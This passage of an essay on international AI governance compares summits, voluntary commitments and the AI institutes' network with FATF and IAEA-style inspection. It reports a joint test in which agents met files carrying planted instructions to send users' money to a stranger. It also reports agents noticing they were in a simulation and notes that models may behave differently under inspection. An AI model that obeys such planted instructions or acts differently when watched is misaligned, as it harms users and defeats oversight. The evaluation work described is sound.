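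The Paris summit in February 2025 widened the subject to jobs, access and sustainability. The official text mentions participants from over 100 countries (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders counted 62 signatories and complained that the text contained no concrete measures. China and the EU signed, but the United States and Britain did not (MIA, *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use*, 2025). A British spokesperson, quoted by The Standard, wanted more clarity on global governance and on the "harder questions around national security". Britain had started the summits, but it faced no consequences for refusing to sign the third one's declaration.

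Eighty-six countries signed a statement on AI in Delhi in February 2026, including the United States, even though its delegation rejected global governance at the same event. Free Malaysia Today reports that the Indian hosts delayed the statement by a day to collect more signatures, and that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all, and wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

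The number of signatories roughly tripled between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, but governments committed to no more in the later texts than in the first. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since states readily join agreements that don't require them to change. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027.

### Who kept their promises

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the sixteen companies that originally signed the Seoul commitment when the deadline passed in February 2025. Ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. The existing frameworks had vague risk thresholds, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. When researchers scored these against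 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, Anthropic again came first, with 34 percent.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) similarly scored sixteen companies on promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, based on what they had made public. These promises were domestic, but many of the same firms were involved. Six companies scored at least 66 percent. The other ten scored 60 percent or less, averaging 40.7 percent.

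The top six were exactly the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical advice on meeting such commitments. Belonging to a small club with shared methods may have helped them behave better. But the six are also among the largest and richest developers, and all signed in the first round, when the firms most comfortable with the promises were likely to come forward.

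All these scores measure only published evidence. A company may take precautions it never describes, or publish an excellent policy and ignore it. Still, the results suggest that voluntary promises led many companies to write something down, especially when there was a deadline, but were much less effective at getting them to say when they would stop.

There is less evidence on governments. At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement included none.

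### The network of AI institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes is more technical. It began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

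The network's main product is a set of joint tests. Its members ran the first in November 2024 and the second in February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. A third followed later that year. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second test, in which institutes tested how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili.

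The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of private information, in which testers gave two models tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the criminal request, or if it did the harmless task without falling into the trap.

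The agents did badly. The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14 to 35 percent. Because human judges are slow and expensive, the testers also used two other models to judge the results. Their judgments differed from those of humans in 15 to 41 percent of cases and were usually too lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judging models treated the request as legitimate.

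Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two models on practice break-ins and varied one setting at a time, such as the tools the agent could use or the amount of text it could process. They wanted to learn how much a score depends on the test's setup.

This is useful to anyone who may have to check an AI agreement. A government can't accuse another of releasing a dangerous model based on a test whose automated judge is wrong a third of the time. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, so a model might behave differently under inspection. But each score in the strand on fraud and leaks came from a single run, and Seah and colleagues stress that they were studying the methods and not the models. They call the models "Model A" and "Model B", so the exercise didn't embarrass any developer or put pressure on anyone.

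The work is also unevenly shared. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports to record what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the two countries may have preferred this. But a government that can't run a test itself has to trust another government's results, which would be a serious weakness in a dispute about compliance.

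The United States shows how easily a member can step back. It helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. It remains a member, hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and contributed test software, but no rule obliges it to do more. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

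In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how independent testers should choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. It doesn't define what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

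### The G7 questionnaire and the Paris Call

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The code contains eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. Since April 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. Readers can compare companies' answers, and a false answer could embarrass the company that gave it. But companies choose whether to take part, and no outside team checks their answers on site.

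President Macron's Paris Call for AI Security, launched on 9 November 2026, is more ambitious. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, drawing on NAAIMES. The framework will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will also publish non-sensitive results in a public repository and strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to set up ways of shutting them down. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage.

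If the signatories carry this out, published reviews, common methods and shared warnings will be available in one place. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no penalties. The first states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The United States, Britain and Japan were not among them, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the British and Japanese leaders attended the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so these American companies have made commitments that their government has not.

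Macron's proposal to make the principles a condition of market access would add a penalty for staying out, which the other AI networks lack. It would also make the arrangement more than a voluntary call, because a government or the EU would have to pass a law to close its market.

### A network of two

The smallest AI arrangement is between the US and China. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

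The White House gave no date for the channel to open. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end".

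A working hotline is of little use if nobody with authority answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely trigger for the channel is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, also quoted there, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it can only pass on incidents it knows about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and find technical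 staff to run the channel.

Both countries have a good reason to use it. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was not an attack. But a warning also reveals to a rival what the sender's models can do and where its security failed, and the rival might not believe it. Neither side has a way to discover an incident that stayed inside the other country. The only pressure to report comes from the two countries having to keep dealing with each other, and that pressure works slowly if failures to report go unnoticed.

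The spoken understanding on military AI that came out of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is vaguer still. VOA notes that it appeared in no written statement, and Bessent's descriptions of it vary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", and then of not launching a major operation without a human. The first version would require a person to approve each target a drone selects, while the last would let a general order an attack and leave the drones to choose the targets.

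An earlier promise was narrower but clearer. In November 2024, the White House announced that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Until someone writes down the Shenzhen understanding, no one can prove that China or the United States has broken it.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees value in talks that help each side understand the risks. That seems right, since the channel could prevent a misunderstanding, though it places no limit on what either country builds.

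### How a task force without a treaty changed the world's banking laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a much better example for defenders of loose networks than any of these. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as honest income, and it later took on the financing of terrorism. It has 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional partner bodies. No treaty obliges them to do so, but the pressure on them builds in stages.

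1. FATF sets 40 recommendations. Countries should, for example, make money laundering a crime and require banks to check who their customers are.
2. Officials from other countries evaluate each country in turn. They read its laws, visit for about two weeks, and interview regulators, police and banks. Then they grade the country on each recommendation and on whether the system works in practice. FATF members debate the report and publish it.
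3. A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve.
4. If it doesn't, FATF may put it on a public "grey list", with a plan of action and deadlines. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in October 2022 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.
5. Banks abroad react. They ask more questions about payments from a listed country, charge more, or close accounts altogether.
6. The country's own banks and exporters, who are now losing business, press their government to pass the missing laws. FATF sends evaluators back to check before it removes the country from the list.

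This can work quickly, as it did in the Philippines. FATF put the country on an early version of the list in June 2000 and threatened further measures if it had no money-laundering law by the end of September 2001. The Philippine Congress passed the country's first such law on 29 September.

One case could be a coincidence. In a 2019 article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, political scientist Julia Morse systematically compared when countries criminalized terrorist financing as FATF requires. Countries on FATF's list were significantly more likely to adopt such laws than others. Morse argues that this is because banks trust FATF's judgment and move their business away from the countries it names. She developed this argument in a book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022).

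Some independent research supports the step that involves money. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. But Olga Balakina and colleagues found in 2017 that listing had no clear effect on international bank flows. Both findings are closer to Morse's than they look, because a government may act to avoid a loss that it fears but never suffers.

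FATF has clearly changed countries' laws, but its effect on crime is much harder to establish. In 2022 it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, though it graded most countries much lower on results. Some of the reform was only paperwork, and some did harm. Nervous banks have dropped honest charities and migrants' money-transfer firms along with criminals, and a few governments have used the new laws against their critics.

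FATF has also been gentler with powerful countries. In 2016, evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for failing to record who really owns companies, but FATF did not list it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine. But its members decide by consensus, and they have not agreed to put Russia on either list, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

### Would the same method work for AI?

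FATF depends on several conditions. The table sets each one against the situation in AI at the end of 2026.

| What the method needs | Money laundering | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A standard precise enough to grade | 40 recommendations with detailed criteria | Guidance on how to test, but no agreed limit on what a model may do |
| Evaluators who can see the evidence | Officials read laws and interview banks | Institutes test the models that developers choose to share |
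| A public verdict that names the country | Lists updated three times a year | Joint tests with anonymous models |
| Outsiders with a reason to react | Banks that fear fines and fraud | Customers, insurers and cloud companies, with no list to react to |
| A target that needs those outsiders | Most countries need foreign banks | The leading AI powers have huge markets at home |

Governments could meet the first three conditions without solving the hard problem of measuring what a model can do. FATF grades countries mostly on their laws and how they apply them, and an AI task force could do the same. In two weeks, a visiting team could check whether a country requires tests before release, whether companies must report serious incidents and to whom, and whether employees can raise the alarm without losing their jobs. A country with excellent laws could still have a secret training run, but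 at least the basic rules would be in place everywhere.

The fourth condition is harder to meet. Banks avoid listed countries partly because governments punish them for handling dirty money. HSBC, a British bank, paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle American charges over its failure to stop money laundering. The EU also requires its banks to make extra checks on high-risk countries, and its list mostly follows FATF's. National law therefore backs the market pressure that Morse describes. An AI list would need similar legal backing, such as making hospitals liable if they buy untested models from listed countries. Macron's condition of market access would provide that backing directly.

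The last condition is the most likely to fail. The Philippines had to satisfy foreign bankers because its companies and workers abroad depended on them. An American developer would lose much revenue if Europe shut it out, so a European requirement might well change how the company tests its products. It is less likely to change what the US government allows, and the Chinese government could accept the loss. The US government was also a driving force behind FATF, whose lists work partly because so much of the world's trade runs through dollars and American banks. For an AI version, that government would have to stop rejecting the whole idea.

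The method therefore looks more promising for the countries in between. A government that wants to host large data centres for foreign companies, or sell AI services abroad, needs the trust of customers and suppliers, much as the Philippines needed banks. A grey list could discourage such countries from offering developers a place to escape the rules.

### Quick to start and easy to leave

A network's clearest advantage is speed. The AI institutes ran their first joint test the same month they formed their network, whereas the UN took almost five years to agree on its cybercrime convention. Members can also correct their testing methods as they go. They used one judging model in the second exercise, then added another in the third to make the results more reliable. If a treaty had fixed the method in 2025, that change would have required an amendment, and governments ratify amendments more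 slowly than AI models change.

A small membership also helps, because ten institutes with similar expertise can argue about the details of a test, which would be unworkable among 193 delegations. But it leaves out the people who most need convincing. China takes no part in NAAIMES, so Chinese officials have little reason to accept its results, and Kenya is the only African member. A network could invite more countries to its tests without giving all of them a veto, but it would then have to decide whether to share test methods with a rival that might use them to make a dangerous model look safe.

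It is harder to stop members from leaving. They stay in a network because it suits them, and they are most tempted to leave when a rule starts to work against their interests. This hardly matters for sharing incident reports or improving tests, because a member that leaves loses more than it gains. But a government that secretly exceeded a limit on AI training might gain a lead over its rivals, and losing its seat at the next workshop would not outweigh that lead.

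Negotiators could still use a network to prepare for something stronger. The institutes' work on tests would save a future inspection agency years of argument about methods, but it can't give that agency a right of entry. Today, each institute can test a company's unreleased models only if the company or the institute's own national law allows it.

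## How an inspection agency works

Unlike the AI institutes, an inspection agency has a legal right to enter sites, which governments grant in advance by treaty. Most proposals for an AI agency start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. The IAEA is good at checking what countries declare, but for more than thirty years it was poor at finding what they hid. An AI agency could easily have the same weakness.

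### From a declaration to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The country declares all its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each plant that handles it, so inspectors know where material could leave the plant.

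After that, much of the work is bookkeeping. Plant operators record every delivery and shipment, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site. If a store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should hold 110. If inspectors find only 102, someone has to explain the missing 8 kilograms.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is eight kilograms, the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb. For uranium, the amount depends on how enriched the material is. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. The agency also sets a time within which it should detect a diversion, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

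| Material | Significant quantity | Detect within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Bookkeeping alone can't meet these targets everywhere. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore seal containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and leave cameras running between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the agency's own figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. IAEA staff make roughly 3,000 verification visits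 a year. The agency spends more than a third of its regular budget of just over €400 million on safeguards.

Analysts in Vienna compare the declarations with inspectors' measurements, satellite images, trade records and tips from national intelligence services. If they can't resolve a discrepancy, the director general takes it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. It then reports the country to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea and Iran.

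A permanent member of the Security Council can still block the penalty but not the finding, which is an improvement on a UN venue, where a veto can stop both. But the IAEA itself has little power to punish anyone. Akash Wasil, one of the scholars in Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy, cites the agency's trouble with enforcement as one reason to be cautious about copying it.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

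Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year to check the reactor fuel, some of it highly enriched uranium from France and the Soviet Union. Under the safeguards agreement, they normally visited only agreed points in the declared buildings. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used that power to visit an undeclared site.

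In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq installed calutrons, machines that separate uranium with huge magnets. American engineers had used them in the Second World War, and most experts thought them obsolete. The rules also helped Iraq hide its plans, because a country didn't have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until about six months before nuclear material arrived there.

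The programme became known because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait in 1991 and the Security Council then ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. In June an inspection team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In July the Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any country.

Inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear fuel in November 1990 and correctly reported that it was all there. But Iraq had already started a crash plan to extract the uranium from that fuel and build one bomb, and the six months between inspections gave it time to try. Allied bombing ended the plan in January 1991.

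Governments took six years to agree on a remedy, the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, workshops that make enrichment equipment, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can interview operators and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary. By mid-2025 it was in force in more than 140 countries, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, had not accepted it.

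An AI agency that checked only declared data centres would repeat the arrangement that failed in Iraq. It would also have less evidence to find than nuclear inspectors do. Uranium enrichment can leave particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab years later, but a training run leaves little except electricity bills once someone has removed the chips and wiped the disks.

### A power that no country has used

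The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any of the 193 members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country may not refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends a team, unless three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The host country may cover unrelated equipment and log off computers, but it must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

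In the convention's first 28 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia of breaking the convention but has not asked for one there. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, can expect a demand for an inspection in return, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. A guilty country might also clean the site within four days. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure that.

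The OPCW's routine inspections have achieved more. Its inspectors confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, ending with the American one in July 2023.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an example of what can happen without inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret germ-weapons programme. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes the convention in a comparison of security agreements, covering their powers, their governing bodies and how members broke them. It recommends that an AI agreement have strong verification, a balance of power between members, and a way to adapt as the technology changes. Those aims can conflict, because giving more countries a say usually makes an agreement slower to change.

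### A draft AI treaty, article by article

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty with fifteen articles. The institute is an American group that believes superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Many AI researchers think the danger is much smaller, but a milder treaty would need most of the same institutions.

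**Membership.** Under Articles I and III, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. A Coalition Technical Body would play the role that staff play at the IAEA, under a director general whom the Council appoints for four years. Including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be difficult because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

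Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared sites and list the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. Broken chips would stay on the list until they were destroyed under supervision. Article VI adds monitors at chip factories so that new chips are recorded as soon as they are made.

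This applies the IAEA's bookkeeping to chips, but there would probably be many more sites than the 700 or so nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors. The Technical Body could order a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places.

**Inspectors' rights.** The draft bans the largest training runs. Under Article IV, medium-sized ones could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site both approved them in writing. Inspectors could examine the training code and data under supervision but could not take storage devices away. Article VII provides for continuous checks at declared sites. If the Technical Body couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

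Articles VIII and IX go well beyond what the IAEA does. They restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, and let American and Chinese officials interview researchers. Article X offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The host would have to admit the team within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

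An exception in Article VII could undo much of this. Sensitive facilities might have "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" and more automated monitoring instead. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably insist on a similar exception, but a government that planned to cheat would choose such a facility, just as Iraq used buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

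**Decisions.** The Council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block any challenge inspection, including one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues' draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty but reverses its voting rule, under which an OPCW inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

The draft partly makes up for this by requiring the Technical Body to give both governments everything it learns. A veto therefore couldn't hide existing evidence from the rival, though it could stop the rival from getting more. A country accused under Article XI would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order extra monitoring or make the country give up chips, but again only by consensus. Article XII lets members act without waiting for the Council, including by force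 as a last resort.

The draft is better designed for speed. If delay would be dangerous, the director general could immediately tighten the limits on training for up to 30 days. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body could test permitted models to see whether the limits needed to change. For longer-term changes, Article XIV would let the Council amend the treaty on its own. Members outside the Council could only make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years.

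**Withdrawal.** Article XV requires 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country leaving to build more powerful AI seems unlikely to do so. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as giving the United States and China switches to shut down each other's chips, or putting important data centres in third countries.

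### One laboratory, or many regulators

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a global limit but would let one institution exceed it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), he and two colleagues proposed a joint international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop the most advanced AI. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he co-wrote, adds an international commission to set the rules and a tribunal to hear disputes. With a tribunal, the United States and China would no longer be the only judges of their own conduct. However, a single laboratory would be an obvious target for spies, and its members would fight over control of it.

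Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives national governments a larger role. It combines caps on computing with national licensing, legal liability for developers and controls built into chips. Countries could start on much of this before an international agency existed. But each government would be policing its own companies, and rival countries would still want to check that it was enforcing the rules.

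Another plan, by Haydn Belfield, divides the work between several institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises it as a combination of national regulation, an agency modelled on the IAEA, a separate agreement on secure chips, and an American-led partnership to develop frontier AI. China might accept the agency but would have an obvious objection to the partnership.

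### Chips in place of uranium

A common criticism of an "IAEA for AI" is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, replies that inspectors could track chips instead. He thinks this could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification, if governments develop the methods in time.

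Advanced chips are scarce enough to make this plausible. Scher and colleagues point out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American prosecutors broke it up. At about $31,000 each, the price that Scher and colleagues' figures imply, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough for 320 clusters of 16.

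A limit on uranium also stays useful for longer than a limit on chips. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, so the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. The computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to complete a training run of the size their treaty bans. After three more years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days.

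The draft treaty restricts research as well as chips because the scarcity of chips will not protect it for long unless the research ban works. If governments rejected the ban, they would have to keep lowering the limit on unmonitored computing until it covered equipment that many people own. But a few people doing research on ordinary computers are much harder to find than a chip factory.

Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Stolen weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied and given to many people, and inspecting the original data centre would not get those copies back.

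Inspectors would also face the problem seen in the institutes' joint tests, where some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. A model, unlike a stock of plutonium, can behave differently when it is being inspected. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. An AI agency would therefore do better to base its findings on chips and computing where it can, and treat model test results as weaker evidence.

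Other critics in Hatz's review say that AI moves too fast for an institution like the IAEA, that private companies lead its development, and that no event has united governments as Hiroshima did. Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because nuclear history includes failures to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

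China might see an AI freeze in the same way. The draft treaty would let developers keep using models they had already trained above the limit, so the country with the best models when the treaty was signed would keep an advantage. Scher and colleagues list the opposite drawback, that the United States would give up its lead. Both governments could plausibly feel they had got the worse deal.

### Secrets and power

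Inspectors in a data centre might see model weights worth billions of dollars, military work or customers' private data. Governments have some reason to worry about this, because in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Some checks could confirm compliance without exposing secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that run only software both sides have approved and reveal only the agreed result. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of a company's computing in a data centre that both sides trust. But most of these methods need years of development, and today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Counting chips and installing cameras could start immediately. For its first few years,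 an agency would therefore have to rely mainly on on-site inspectors, the option that governments with secrets like least.

Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. An IAEA seal, for example, doesn't keep anyone out, but inspectors who find one broken know where to look. This standard is sensible only if inspectors can return quickly, because a government that can delay them could copy a file in the meantime.

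A second fear is that the agency would have too much power. Officials who track researchers and can switch off data centres could also help a government silence its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up in charge of it. Only readers who share this forecast will accept their argument.

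A more general safeguard is to require several parties to approve each important decision. The draft requires two, which protects the United States and China from each other but does little for other countries. India or France would host American and Chinese inspectors, but would have no vote on amendments and could not block an inspection that the two powers both wanted. The IAEA's 35-member Board spreads power much more widely. Adding countries to the AI Council would protect more of them, but under the consensus rule each new member could also block an inspection. A majority vote would solve that problem, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept it.

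### What members would get in return

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA also helps members use nuclear methods in medicine, farming and electricity generation.

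The five powers didn't have to accept the same inspections, although they have opened some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency would have to begin with the two strongest countries, the United States and China, because they have most of the relevant computing power. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent on this point, since it binds strong and weak members equally. The main benefit of an AI treaty for the United States and China would be each other's restraint.

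Other countries would need a different reason to join. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could keep buying chips and running existing models, while countries outside would lose their chip supply. That is a strong incentive for a country with large data centres, although it mostly lets the country keep what it already has. It is a much weaker incentive for a country with no AI chips. In a study that Gomes cites, only 39 countries hosted public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of those countries had the processors used for AI.

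These countries would probably want something new, such as subsidised computing or help adapting models to their own languages and public services. Hatz describes two proposals that include such benefits: O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" and Emery-Xu and colleagues' AI version of the nuclear treaty. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody monitors.

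The offer would have to be better than what countries can get free. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and a government can download many of them without admitting inspectors. By contrast, even when the United States and Canada supplied nuclear reactors as aid, they could set conditions before delivery.

Generous terms also carry a risk, because a country could expel the inspectors and then train a forbidden model on chips it had received as a reward for joining. Iraq planned to make its emergency nuclear bomb from fuel it had obtained through legal trade. It would be safer to keep the chips in monitored data centres elsewhere and let poorer members use them over the internet. But those members would then depend on foreign governments for their computing, and many want their own AI to avoid that dependence.

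## Why missiles were easier to count than AI capabilities

An agency's inspectors need something to count. American and Soviet negotiators could count missile silos, which are large concrete shafts, because from the 1960s each country could photograph the other's from space. The two governments designed their first limits on long-range nuclear missiles around those photographs. Photographs can't show what an AI model is able to do, so an AI agreement can copy the missile treaties only if it limits something other than capabilities.

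### What satellites could see

The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960. Until then, American officials had argued over whether the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, after a year of photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers ready to use.

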